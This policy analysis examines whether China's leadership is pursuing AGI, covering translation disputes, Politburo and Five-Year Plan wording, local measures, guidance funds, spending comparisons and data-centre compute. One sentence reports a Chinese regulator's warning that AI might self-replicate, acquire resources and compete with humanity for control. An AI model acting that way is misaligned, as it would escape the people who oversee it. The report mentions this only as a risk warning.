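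William Hannas and his CSET colleague Huey-Meei Chang think this ambiguity is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that the computer scientist Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term as an equivalent for AGI. Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel, they said, had popularised the English phrase in the early 2000s. Hannas and Chang's team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, a survey in a Chinese automation journal.

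That is good evidence about researchers but weaker evidence about officials, because people can use the English letters "AGI" loosely too. CCID (2025), a research institute under China's industry ministry, measured the "general AI industry" by the worldwide market for large language models, which means it counted products already on sale as general AI.

Chinese scholars have noticed that the term is ambiguous. The philosopher Yan Hongxiu distinguishes two senses of "general", one meaning only "not confined to one field" and the other "resembling human intelligence". Liu Yongmou writes that technical specialists have no consistent definition of the term, and urges policymakers to examine the competing uses carefully.

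Translators have to choose one meaning of *tongyong*, and CSET's have not always chosen the one Hannas and Chang would. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, Yuan (2025) interviewed the head of BIGAI, a state-backed institute in Beijing, about why China should explore several routes to *tongyong* AI, including modelling human cognition. CSET's translator rendered the term as "general purpose AI". Zhu's institute is trying to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people, so the translation probably understates what he meant.

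A speaker can avoid the ambiguity. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, did so at a 2023 conference by reversing the word order to 人工通用智能 and adding "AGI" (Tsinghua AIR 2023). He said that generative AI offered a route to AGI but was not yet AGI.

### The main texts

The term appears in three of the five national texts that analysts cite most often.

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | Close translation |
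|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | 勇闯人工智能科技前沿的"无人区" | Boldly enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Attach importance to the development of general AI |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | 占领先机、赢得优势 | Seize the early initiative and win an advantage |
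| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general AI |

The State Council's 2017 plan used the term AGI once, in a box of research topics. It appears in the last of five topics under "big data intelligence", one of eight areas of theory. In the Chinese, "general" could describe either the AI or the mathematical models. Creemers and colleagues translated the phrase as "common AI data models and theories", which hides the term from English readers. Jamestown's analysts, who think Beijing pursues AGI and adoption together, wrote "general artificial intelligence" and treated the phrase as part of the State Council's definition of new-generation AI. One topic in a list is weak evidence for that reading. Later in the same article, they say national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name, which contradicts the phrase they quoted.

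A different line in the State Council's 2017 AI plan better supports analysts who think China's leaders mean AGI. It asked researchers for systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", so officials were willing to write about human-level ability five years before ChatGPT. But they were describing "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which keeps a person in the loop, and they set no date for it. The plan also opens with a call for a "first-mover advantage" in AI generally. USCC's commissioners later made the same argument about AGI.

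In October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, at which an outside expert lectured the leadership and Xi then gave a speech. Lower officials learn what he thinks important from the party's official summary, or readout. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout does not mention AGI. Xi told scientists to charge into the "no man's land" and make "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs". Jamestown's analysts see this as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, but his words do not show that he had even heard of AGI. He spent much more of the speech on industry, hospitals, schools, housing and public security, and he wanted demand to guide the technology and the market to drive it. Six weeks earlier he had written to an AI conference in Shanghai about economic development, public services and city management, according to a lecture translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese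 Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo used the term general AI in the readout of an ordinary meeting on the economy. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for GovAI, identifies this as the first time a readout had promoted general AI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI* gives the whole passage, in which the sentence on general AI comes straight after instructions to build charging stations for electric cars and renovate the power grid. The same sentence asks officials to foster an "innovative ecosystem" and guard against risks.

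Heide lists three possible translations: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. He also cites a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which quoted the Politburo and described a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A system would have to be more than a useful chatbot to meet this definition, but the definition does not compare the system with people.

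### The People's Daily explanation

After the leadership uses a new phrase, party newspapers usually explain it to officials. ChinaTalk's Skeptic relies heavily on an article in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published about two months after the 2023 meeting. The article referred to the Politburo's statement, distinguished specialised from general-purpose AI, and said the general kind was still in its "early stages". The distinction was about how many tasks a system could do, not whether it could outthink people.

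A People's Daily commentary of 26 June 2023 may be the same article. According to The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a South China Morning Post report, the commentary predicted that general AI would become an important force in industry. It warned about intellectual property, privacy and online fraud. The uses it listed were office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting, which are poor examples of what a machine as capable as a person could do.

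This is the best evidence that the leadership meant general-purpose AI in 2023, but the newspaper has since published a different view. Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo in 2018, wrote *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* for it in February 2025, as part of a series on studying Xi's thought. According to ChinaTalk's Believer, Gao argued that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". "Strong AI" usually implies close to human ability. Gao directs a state laboratory that would gain from more funding, and he was not announcing policy. Still, people who advise the leadership have plainly considered more than narrow uses such as weather forecasting.

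### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

The term "AGI" was again missing from the readout of the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI, only its second on the subject. CSET translated the readout from Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi called for the country to be "strongly oriented toward applications", a phrase that also appears in the headline. He asked officials to make full use of the new whole-nation system, which gives some support to the view that Beijing wants to direct AI from the centre. But the technologies he said China should concentrate on were high-end chips and basic software.

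CSET's translation makes Xi sound slightly more aggressive than the Chinese readout does. Xi used the same word, *youshi* (优势), to describe the whole-nation system and to say what China must win in AI. CSET translated the first as "advantages" and the second as "superiority", while Jamestown translated the second phrase as "win the advantage". Xi was certainly talking about competition, though, because the phrase just before the second *youshi*, *zhanling xianji* (占领先机), carries the idea of getting in early.

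Specialists in a DigiChina forum, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, drew very different conclusions from the session. Kristy Loke thought the leadership saw adoption as the way to win the competition with the United States and had no interest in racing to an "elusive" AGI. Paul Triolo thought Chinese leaders feared that Washington would reach AGI first and use it against them, and described their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan described officials as "tacitly supportive" of AGI so long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* also concludes that the leadership puts adoption ahead of AGI, based mainly on the official headline.

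Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in the forum that the readout did not mention AGI, generative AI, large language models or reasoning models, even though DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier. She also noted that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older specialist in computer vision. The Politburo obviously knew about DeepSeek, so its silence about a technology does not prove that it had no interest. The absence of AGI from the readout is therefore weaker evidence against an AGI push than AEI's account suggests. It is also hard to see how Jamestown can treat the same silence as a "tacit endorsement".

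### The 2026 clause and whether it came first

The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and includes a clause on exploring development paths for general AI. Two contributors to DigiChina's forum on the plan translated that last term differently. Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence", while Costigan argued for "general-purpose AI" on the grounds that the Chinese term describes how widely people can use a tool rather than how human it is.

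Costigan's translation is less convincing here than it would have been in 2023. By 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, so the government would hardly need to explore paths towards them. Qian also points out that the drafters mentioned large general-purpose models separately, which favours the stronger meaning. The drafters probably meant something well beyond today's models, though not necessarily a machine that matches people at everything.

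The plan's instruction to "explore" general AI is not necessarily a commitment to build it soon. Costigan noticed that the government's 2026 work report left out general AI, and inferred that officials saw it as a long-term goal. "Explore" is also mild wording for a plan that promises "unconventional measures" for chips.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objected that the same Chinese phrase had been in official plans since 2017. The phrase does appear in the 2017 plan, so Trivium's claim is false if read literally. But in 2017 the State Council listed it as a research topic, and in 2023 the Politburo used it in a meeting readout, which is not a plan. The 2026 plan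 was the first major national plan to make the development of general AI a line of policy in its own right.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion also argued that the 2026 clause would commit resources as the 2017 topic had not, because a five-year plan sets priorities that usually feed into promotion criteria for provincial leaders. That reasonably describes how the plans work, but the effect depends on a target that someone can check. Beijing can judge a governor on the number of factories that use AI, but it would struggle to measure progress in exploring a path.

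### What local governments fund under the name

Local officials have used the term AGI much more freely than the national leadership. ChinaTalk found that Beijing's city government was funding an "AGI Innovation Park" as early as 2021. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, several cities and provinces produced their own measures on general AI.

| Place | Measure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
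| Beijing, May 2023 | Measures to promote general AI, with an industry partnership plan | Subsidised computing for developers of large models, shared training data, research on algorithms, safety tests |
| Anhui, 2023 to 2025 | Three-year action plan for general AI, tied to a competition with over 300 teams | Finance and publicity for winning application projects, with subsidies for those that set up in the province |
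| Shanghai, April 2025 | Notice on general AI innovation projects | Embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence |

The city of Beijing's measures come closest to a programme for frontier models. Heide describes a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and a "data partnership" with nine initial members. City officials also wanted research on reasoning, agents and alternative approaches to general AI, and showed interest in "intent alignment", or getting a system to do what its users intend. Heide interprets the measures as a clear shift towards the methods of DeepMind and OpenAI.

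The Beijing city government's own documents give a more mixed picture. In its plan for 2023 to 2025, it wanted to push its AI industry "to the forefront of the world" and become an innovation hub with global influence. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the details of the local policies are mostly about healthcare, government services, city management and driverless cars. Heide reports that officials called the need for computing power urgent and planned to draw on spare capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. This shortage is more revealing, because the capital's model developers would probably not have needed computing power from outside the city if the national leadership had ordered a sprint to AGI.

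One phrase in the 2023 measures does seem to have made its way into national policy. The city promised to "explore new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径), and the national plan used almost the same words three years later. This fits Qian's account of an interest in AGI that began lower down and slowly reached the top.

Whether a Chinese policy uses the term "AGI" is a poor guide to how much funding it comes with. In the same month as Beijing's measures, Shenzhen announced a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan under a plan that referred only to AI, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Experts quoted in the report were already warning against cities rushing in and building the same things.

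Local plans written since March 2026 show what officials took from the new Five-Year Plan. In July, Chongqing published a five-year AI plan, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划*, which aims for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy" to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030 and for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents. The adoption target comes from AI Plus. Local officials evidently found it easier to copy that target than to interpret the clause about development paths.

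### The leadership's statements in 2026

Chinese leaders talked more openly about rivalry and danger in 2026. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi said the development of AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", according to *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (Associated Press, 2026). He also complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a reference to American chip controls, and said that AI must always remain under human control. A leader who expected only better factory software would have less reason to mention human control, but by then it was also a standard line in international diplomacy.

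State security minister Chen Yixin was blunter in a September article, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution", presented it as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, and listed threats to party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military. The article is strong evidence that the security services see AI as a contest, but weaker evidence about AGI, since a security minister would look for threats from chips, cyberattacks and military systems too, and the contest could be about any of these.

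China's internet regulator gave the plainest official description of something like AGI in the 2025 version of its AI safety framework. It warned that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Like the *Qiushi* article of November 2026, this was a warning, not a call to build such a system.

The same Wall Street Journal report includes evidence that depends less on vocabulary. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, officials in Beijing were alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it. In August the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, said it had done so. The officials wanted a cyber capability rather than AGI, but the episode shows that Beijing can react fast to an American lead when it sees a concrete threat.

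### How much one phrase should count

Almost any phrase about AI is consistent with an AGI push, though analysts often argue about whether a particular one is. The better test is how much more likely China's leaders would be to use the phrase if they were pushing for AGI than if they weren't.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leaders have ordered a national push for AGI. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance officials would use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a major document if the leaders had ordered one, and a 60% chance if they had not. The second figure is high because a government that only wanted a large language model industry would probably use the term too.

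If 100 countries were in China's position and 20 of them had a push, the term would appear in 18 of those 20 and in 48 of the other 80. Of the 66 countries where it appeared, 18, or about 27%, would have a push. Seeing the term should therefore make the analyst only slightly more suspicious.

A different sign, such as an order reserving most of the country's advanced chips for training one set of frontier models, might have a probability of 0.5 with a push and 0.05 without one. It would appear in 10 of the 20 countries with a push and 4 of the 80 without, so an analyst who saw it should put the probability of a push at 10 out of 14, or about 71%. Even when there is a push, this sign is much less likely to appear than the phrase, but it is much stronger evidence when it does.

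The calculation is quicker with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 20% is odds of 0.25. The analyst multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the phrase and 10 for the chip order, and gets 0.375 and 2.5. Dividing each result by one plus itself gives probabilities of 27% and 71%. The same method works when a sign does not appear.

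| Evidence | Chance with a push | Chance without | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term appears | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The term never appears | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| The chip order appears | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |
| No chip order appears | 0.5 | 0.95 | 12% |

With these numbers, the analyst would have learned more if officials had never used the term than from seeing them use it. The example also shows why the two sides can read the same clause and still be far apart. Someone who began at 60% would move to about 69% after seeing the term and still be more than 40 points above the person who began at 20%.

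Three independent signs as weak as the phrase would raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 46%. But Chinese officials copy their superiors' wording, so Anhui's and Shanghai's use of the Politburo's term adds little new evidence. Jamestown's long list of local measures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the measures that come with real money for frontier research do add something.

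### Texts that would be better evidence

A definition in a national plan would help most to resolve the translation dispute. If the State Council or a ministry defined general AI as a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, analysts could no longer read the term as "general-purpose". If a ministry instead followed CCID and measured general AI by sales of language models, that would support the "general-purpose" reading. Either would most likely appear in the national AI plans that normally follow a five-year plan.

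Even if Beijing defined AGI, that would not show whether it was in a hurry to build it. Better evidence would be a deadline for a technical capability and a named body responsible for meeting it. China's nuclear weapons programme had both. The phrase "explore development paths" includes neither, and the dated goals in AI Plus are about adoption. Promotion rules that judged provincial leaders on frontier models, and not only on industry size or adoption, would also be strong evidence of a push for AGI.

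The most informative text would be a chip order like the one in the example. Officials can add a phrase to a plan without giving anything up, but such an order would take computing power away from hospitals, factories and local governments. Beijing might well keep the order secret, but it would still have to tell the people who run the data centres and the officials whose projects lost their chips. Some trace would probably turn up in the local notices and newspapers that Hannas and colleagues used for their account of Wuhan.

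## Is the money and computing power centrally concentrated?

Most of the published evidence shows that China's AI money and computing power are spread out, whereas a secret order from Beijing to sprint to AGI would probably have concentrated them in a few teams. The Chinese state supplies most of the country's venture capital, but its funds spread the money over thousands of companies. Private technology companies appear to spend more on computing power than the state does. Many of the country's AI chips are in small, scattered data centres, although the government is now trying to link these together and build bigger ones.

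### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund lets officials invest in an industry they favour without paying the full amount themselves. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how these funds work, drawing on hundreds of Chinese documents. A ministry, province or city sets up the fund, announces a target size and pays part of it from its budget. It then seeks other investors, who usually have to supply 70% to 80% of the target. Officials call this money "social capital". To attract it, the government may give up interest it is owed or agree to cover the other investors' losses.

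Most of these funds are limited partnerships, in which investors put in money and share the gains and losses while a general partner decides what to buy. The general partner can be an outside professional manager, a state-owned investment company or a body created by a government agency. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, while others put money into smaller sub-funds that choose the companies.

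Many of the investors who provide "social capital" are state-owned enterprises and state banks, though the term suggests private money. When a city says it has attracted outside money, much of it may have come from another part of the state.

A fund's announced size is a target, and companies can receive far less. Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan, pays in 2.5 billion and seeks the other 7.5 billion elsewhere. By early 2020, China's guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against targets of 11 trillion, or 43%. At that rate, the city's fund would raise 4.3 billion in total. Luong and colleagues also found that much of the money raised was never invested in projects, partly because officials feared losses. Companies could easily receive only 2 or 3 billion of the announced 10 billion, spread over many years.

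Later figures are only a little better. By 2022 there were 2,107 funds, which had raised 6.51 trillion of a planned 12.84 trillion yuan, according to CSET. An academic study, *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, found that only 26% of the funds had reached their target size by 2021 and only about a third had made any investment.

Local and provincial funds far outnumber national ones, though the national funds are usually much larger. Even the managers of national funds seldom choose companies themselves. They often leave the choice to regional governments or private venture capital firms, according to Wang's ChinaTalk article *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Beijing can therefore direct money to AI without choosing which companies receive it.

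### What the headline totals count

| Announcement | Date | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Capital that state investors pledged for the chip industry |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Capital for young companies across the AI supply chain |
| Bank of China | January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Loans, share purchases, bonds, insurance and leasing that the bank plans to provide |
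| State venture capital guidance fund | March 2025 | $138 billion over 20 years | Money that officials hope to attract from local governments and companies |

These figures can't be added together to get a Chinese AI budget. The Big Fund pays for chips and chipmaking equipment, although it reportedly led DeepSeek's first outside funding round in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that the finance ministry holds the largest stake in the fund's third phase, alongside state banks and local investment firms. The Big Fund also supplied most of the money in the national AI fund, so adding the two together counts some of it twice.

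The state venture fund appears to have launched with about a tenth of its hoped-for total. The head of China's economic planning agency gave that total, $138 billion, in March 2025, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. Less than a year later, the agency and the finance ministry launched what appears to be the same fund with 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion. Its three regional sub-funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern coast, have since signed more than 25 deals in fields including AI, quantum technology and drugs.

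### The $184 billion estimate

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), the economists Beraja, Peng and colleagues calculated that guidance funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This is the best estimate of what the funds have actually put into AI.

The money was hard to trace because 73% of it went first to other funds. The economists combined two commercial databases of investments with China's company registration records, which list shareholders. They traced each investment from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds, until they reached a company that made something. This let them link more than 90% of the money to specific firms.

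The study defined AI firms broadly. It counted any company whose registered business description included a term from a list that contains "machine learning" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies qualified, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. The investment total is therefore better evidence of state investment in digital industry than of investment in AI as most readers would understand it.

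The paper gives little sign that the money is concentrated. Firms received about $19 million on average. AI firms received 23% of the government funds' money and 21% of private funds' money, so officials favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did.

Beraja and colleagues also asked how well the government funds chose firms. Private venture capital clusters in rich coastal provinces, whereas government funds operate nationwide and are overrepresented in poorer provinces. The AI firms they backed looked weaker at first, having produced about a third as much software by the time of investment as firms with private backers.

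After investment, the government-backed firms grew faster. Their software output rose by around 500% by the end of 2023, which the economists see as evidence that the money was not simply wasted. But percentage growth is easier to achieve from a small base. A company that goes from two products to twelve has grown by 500%, while one that goes from six to 24 has grown by only 300% but added 18 products rather than ten. The privately backed firms still had the larger total output. Counting software products is also a poor way to judge frontier AI, where one excellent model matters more than dozens of ordinary applications.

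The paper's evidence that government funds draw in private money is more persuasive. Of the 4,115 firms that received both government and private investment, about 71% got the government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. They seem to have treated direct investment as a sign of official favour and valued that more than the cash.

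The economists caution that their databases rely largely on public disclosures and may overrepresent successful deals. They say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost, and that giving officials so much discretion creates a risk of corruption. They also write that the government body in charge usually supplies most of a fund's capital, while Luong and colleagues put its share at 20% to 30%. Since state enterprises and state banks provide much of the rest, most of the money is public on either account.

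### The state's own AI projects

The AI projects that the central government has publicly announced are far too small for a programme on the scale of an atomic bomb project. If the $300 million "AI megaproject" was divided among 50 research projects, each got about $6 million on average. The industry ministry's 1,024-chip data centres would each have had about 1% as many chips as the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building by early 2025.

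Total government spending on AI research is much harder to establish. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $10 billion for 2018. A study by IDA, an American research institute that advises the federal government, found $138 million in Chinese civilian spending that year that it could fairly compare with the official American figure. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the higher estimate can include any project with some AI in it and the lower one leaves out whatever the analysts could not fairly compare. IDA's analysts considered the comparison credible only for grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation, and partly credible for the megaproject.

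IDA's figure does not include military spending and would not include a secret programme. But the public projects are small, which is evidence against the claim that the state's AGI effort is already openly under way.

### Comparing Chinese and American spending

Commentators often compare the Bank of China's pledge with what American companies spend. The pledge is one trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, and it has to cover chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. That is about 23 times the pledge's yearly amount.

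That ratio is nearly meaningless, because the two figures measure different things. The bank's figure is finance it intends to offer. Borrowers have to repay a loan, and an insurance policy costs the bank nothing unless something goes wrong. A company that sells equity to a fund may spend the money on salaries or keep it for a few years. Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings and equipment, whether the money comes from profits, loans or new shares.

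Adding different kinds of investment together can also count the same money more than once. Suppose a data centre company sells 1 billion yuan of shares to a guidance fund, borrows 2 billion from the Bank of China and spends the 3 billion on servers. A list of Chinese AI investments could include all three amounts and reach 6 billion, although the company bought only 3 billion yuan of servers.

Comparing capital spending on both sides is much fairer. The research firm Rhodium Group expects China's largest technology companies to double their capital spending to $139 billion in 2026, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, which summarized a New York Times article. The four American companies would then spend nearly five times as much, not 23 times.

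Other estimates differ somewhat. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a BOFIT bulletin from the Bank of Finland, reports that Rhodium also put American data centre investment in 2025 at about ten times China's. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that in late 2025 Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in AI-related areas in 2026. That is half of Rhodium's figure, perhaps because Goldman's estimate covers only AI. A gap of five to ten times is a reasonable summary.

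The gap is wider in private AI investment. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports $12.4 billion in China and about $280 billion in the United States in 2025.

Who is spending matters more for the question of central control. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 127 billion a year, and BOFIT reports that the company invested 126 billion in the year to March 2026. Tencent's investment nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to 53 billion yuan. Both are private companies whose promises can be checked against their accounts, while most guidance funds are harder to check.

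### What the dollar figures leave out

Comparisons of spending understate China's support for AI. Officials pay for computing vouchers partly with government bonds, China Daily (2025) reports. These vouchers lower start-ups' recorded costs, so they do not appear in any total of AI investment. Local subsidies may also cover up to 30% of what some data centres spend on AI chips, according to Asia Financial.

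China also has an advantage in electricity. Rui Ma, a specialist in Chinese technology, said after a tour of the country's AI industry that people there considered power for data centres a solved problem (Fortune, 2025). American developers often have to wait for a connection to the grid or build their own power stations.

The state also provides customers. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that a protected home market helps Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research, and that no single Western market could provide as much demand. For a company such as Huawei, this demand could be worth more than all the guidance funds, because customers who can't easily buy from Nvidia need another supplier.

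But the figures also leave out some things that make China's position worse. Advanced chips are far more expensive in China. United Daily News reports that sellers on a Chinese second-hand site were asking nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP that developers who use Chinese chips need two to four times as much computing power to train a model (*As China's 'AI Tigers' go public, analysts warn of mounting costs*, Malay Mail, 2026). A dollar of Chinese capital spending may therefore buy much less useful computing than a dollar of American spending.

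Vouchers, cheap electricity and public contracts are available to many companies, which is what a government would do if it wanted a large AI industry. None of this support points to a concentrated push for AGI.

### Where the chips are

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to OODA Loop's *Stargate of China Plan Emerges to Challenge US as AI Superpower*. Epoch later estimated that American companies acquired the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 to June 2026 and Chinese companies about 2.6 million, some of them smuggled, United Daily News reports.

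These estimates imply American leads of five to one and nearly eight to one, while 80,000 Hours put the lead at about 16 to one. All three place China a distant second. The sources may differ on whether they assign a chip to the country where it is located or to the company that owns it, which matters a lot because Chinese companies rent so much computing power abroad.

China has also used its chips badly. Local governments and private investors rushed to build data centres after ChatGPT came out, announcing more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *China mandates more domestic AI chips for data centres*. Many are in western provinces, where land and power are cheap, and builders expected AI companies to rent them for training. Demand then shifted to running finished models for customers, which works better near big cities.

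The result was a lot of idle equipment. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), an account of an MIT Technology Review investigation, cites Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Asia Financial mentions a state-linked report that put use of the country's AI computing capacity at about 30%. The two figures probably measure slightly different things, but neither is what one would expect from a government that was short of chips and wanted AGI quickly. Such a government would presumably have moved the idle chips to the leading labs or made the labs use them where they were.

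In April 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic could still argue that nobody in China was building a cluster of 100,000 chips, but that argument is now dated. In March 2026, Shenzhen switched on a cluster of about 10,000 chips built entirely with Chinese technology, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. A month later, a cluster of 60,000 Chinese chips was launched in the inland city of Zhengzhou, according to the Henan provincial government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). In July, the server maker Sugon showed the first Chinese-made system of 100,000 chips at the World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

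These clusters show that China can now assemble chips on a scale it couldn't a year earlier. They are weaker evidence of a race to AGI. The Zhengzhou cluster is for scientific work such as drug discovery and new materials, and a product displayed at a trade fair isn't necessarily being used to train models. Chinese chips are also less powerful, so a cluster of 100,000 of them has much less computing power than 100,000 of Nvidia's best.

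Graylin and colleagues found after the same conference that frontier model training still relied largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies access through partners abroad. This counts against the view that Beijing directs the effort, because the chips that matter most for AGI are in other countries and Chinese companies rent them under commercial contracts. Beijing could put pressure on the companies, but it can't reallocate those chips as it could chips in a state data centre.

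### Linking the data centres

The government wants to connect China's scattered chips through a national computing network. RAND describes this as an effort to pool computing power across public and private data centres, so that a customer in one city can use spare chips in another. In 2025 the industry ministry also invited companies to work on 22 technologies for faster and more efficient data centres. According to a translators' note in CSET's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), the ministry's slogan for improving individual centres includes reducing overcapacity.

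In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of linked computing hubs. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the hubs. Government bonds, state investment funds and bank loans would provide most of the money, according to *China Plans $295 Billion AI Investment Focused on Interconnected Network*.

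Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the $295 billion figure in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment the network would generate. It works out at roughly $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026 and the $139 billion that Rhodium expects from China's own technology giants that year. Trivium thinks China will need to spend much more just to spread AI through its economy.

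The network would give the central government more control over computing than it has ever had, but it would not put the chips in one place. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, which is much easier inside one site than between cities hundreds of kilometres apart. A network of scattered centres is better suited to running finished models for hospitals, factories and government offices.

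The new data centres are mostly close enough to large populations to answer users quickly. In the eastern city of Wuhu, 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centres for a total of $37 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* reports that Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia will serve Beijing and Tianjin, Guizhou will serve Guangzhou, and Qingyang in Gansu will serve Chengdu and Chongqing. Operators are also converting older data centres in remote areas to train language models, which would make better use of idle chips for frontier work.

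The industry ministry's five-year plan of September 2026 contains evidence for both sides. OODA Loop's *China Targets Fourfold Boost in AI Computing Capacity by 2030* reports that the plan calls for clusters of 10,000 chips and of 100,000 or more, alongside centres for running models. The plan's target is 9,800 eflops of AI computing by 2030. One eflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and an H100 performs about a thousandth of that in the low-precision arithmetic normal in AI. If the ministry counts in the same way, its target equals about 10 million H100s. The starting point would then be roughly a quarter of that, or about 2.5 million, which is close to Epoch's estimate for Chinese companies.

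China would therefore have about half as much computing power in 2030 as American companies already had in mid-2026. The ministry may exceed its target, as Chinese ministries often do when they set cautious ones. Still, a government that expected whoever has the most computing power to win a decisive race within a few years would probably set a higher target.

The government has asked publicly owned computing hubs to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, and the network plan would raise this to at least 80%. These rules cover whose chips the data centres buy but not who may use them or for what, so they are not the kind of order that would show a push for AGI.

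### More state money, but struggling labs

The strongest evidence of growing state control comes from the venture capital market. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that investors with links to the Chinese government took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

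The state now has a much larger share of a smaller market, in large part because other investors left. The foreign share of Chinese venture deals, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, Wang writes. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 frightened private investors, tensions with Washington drove out American ones, and by 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade. PitchBook's figures fit this account, with Chinese AI deals totaling $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of the $23.3 billion reached in 2021.

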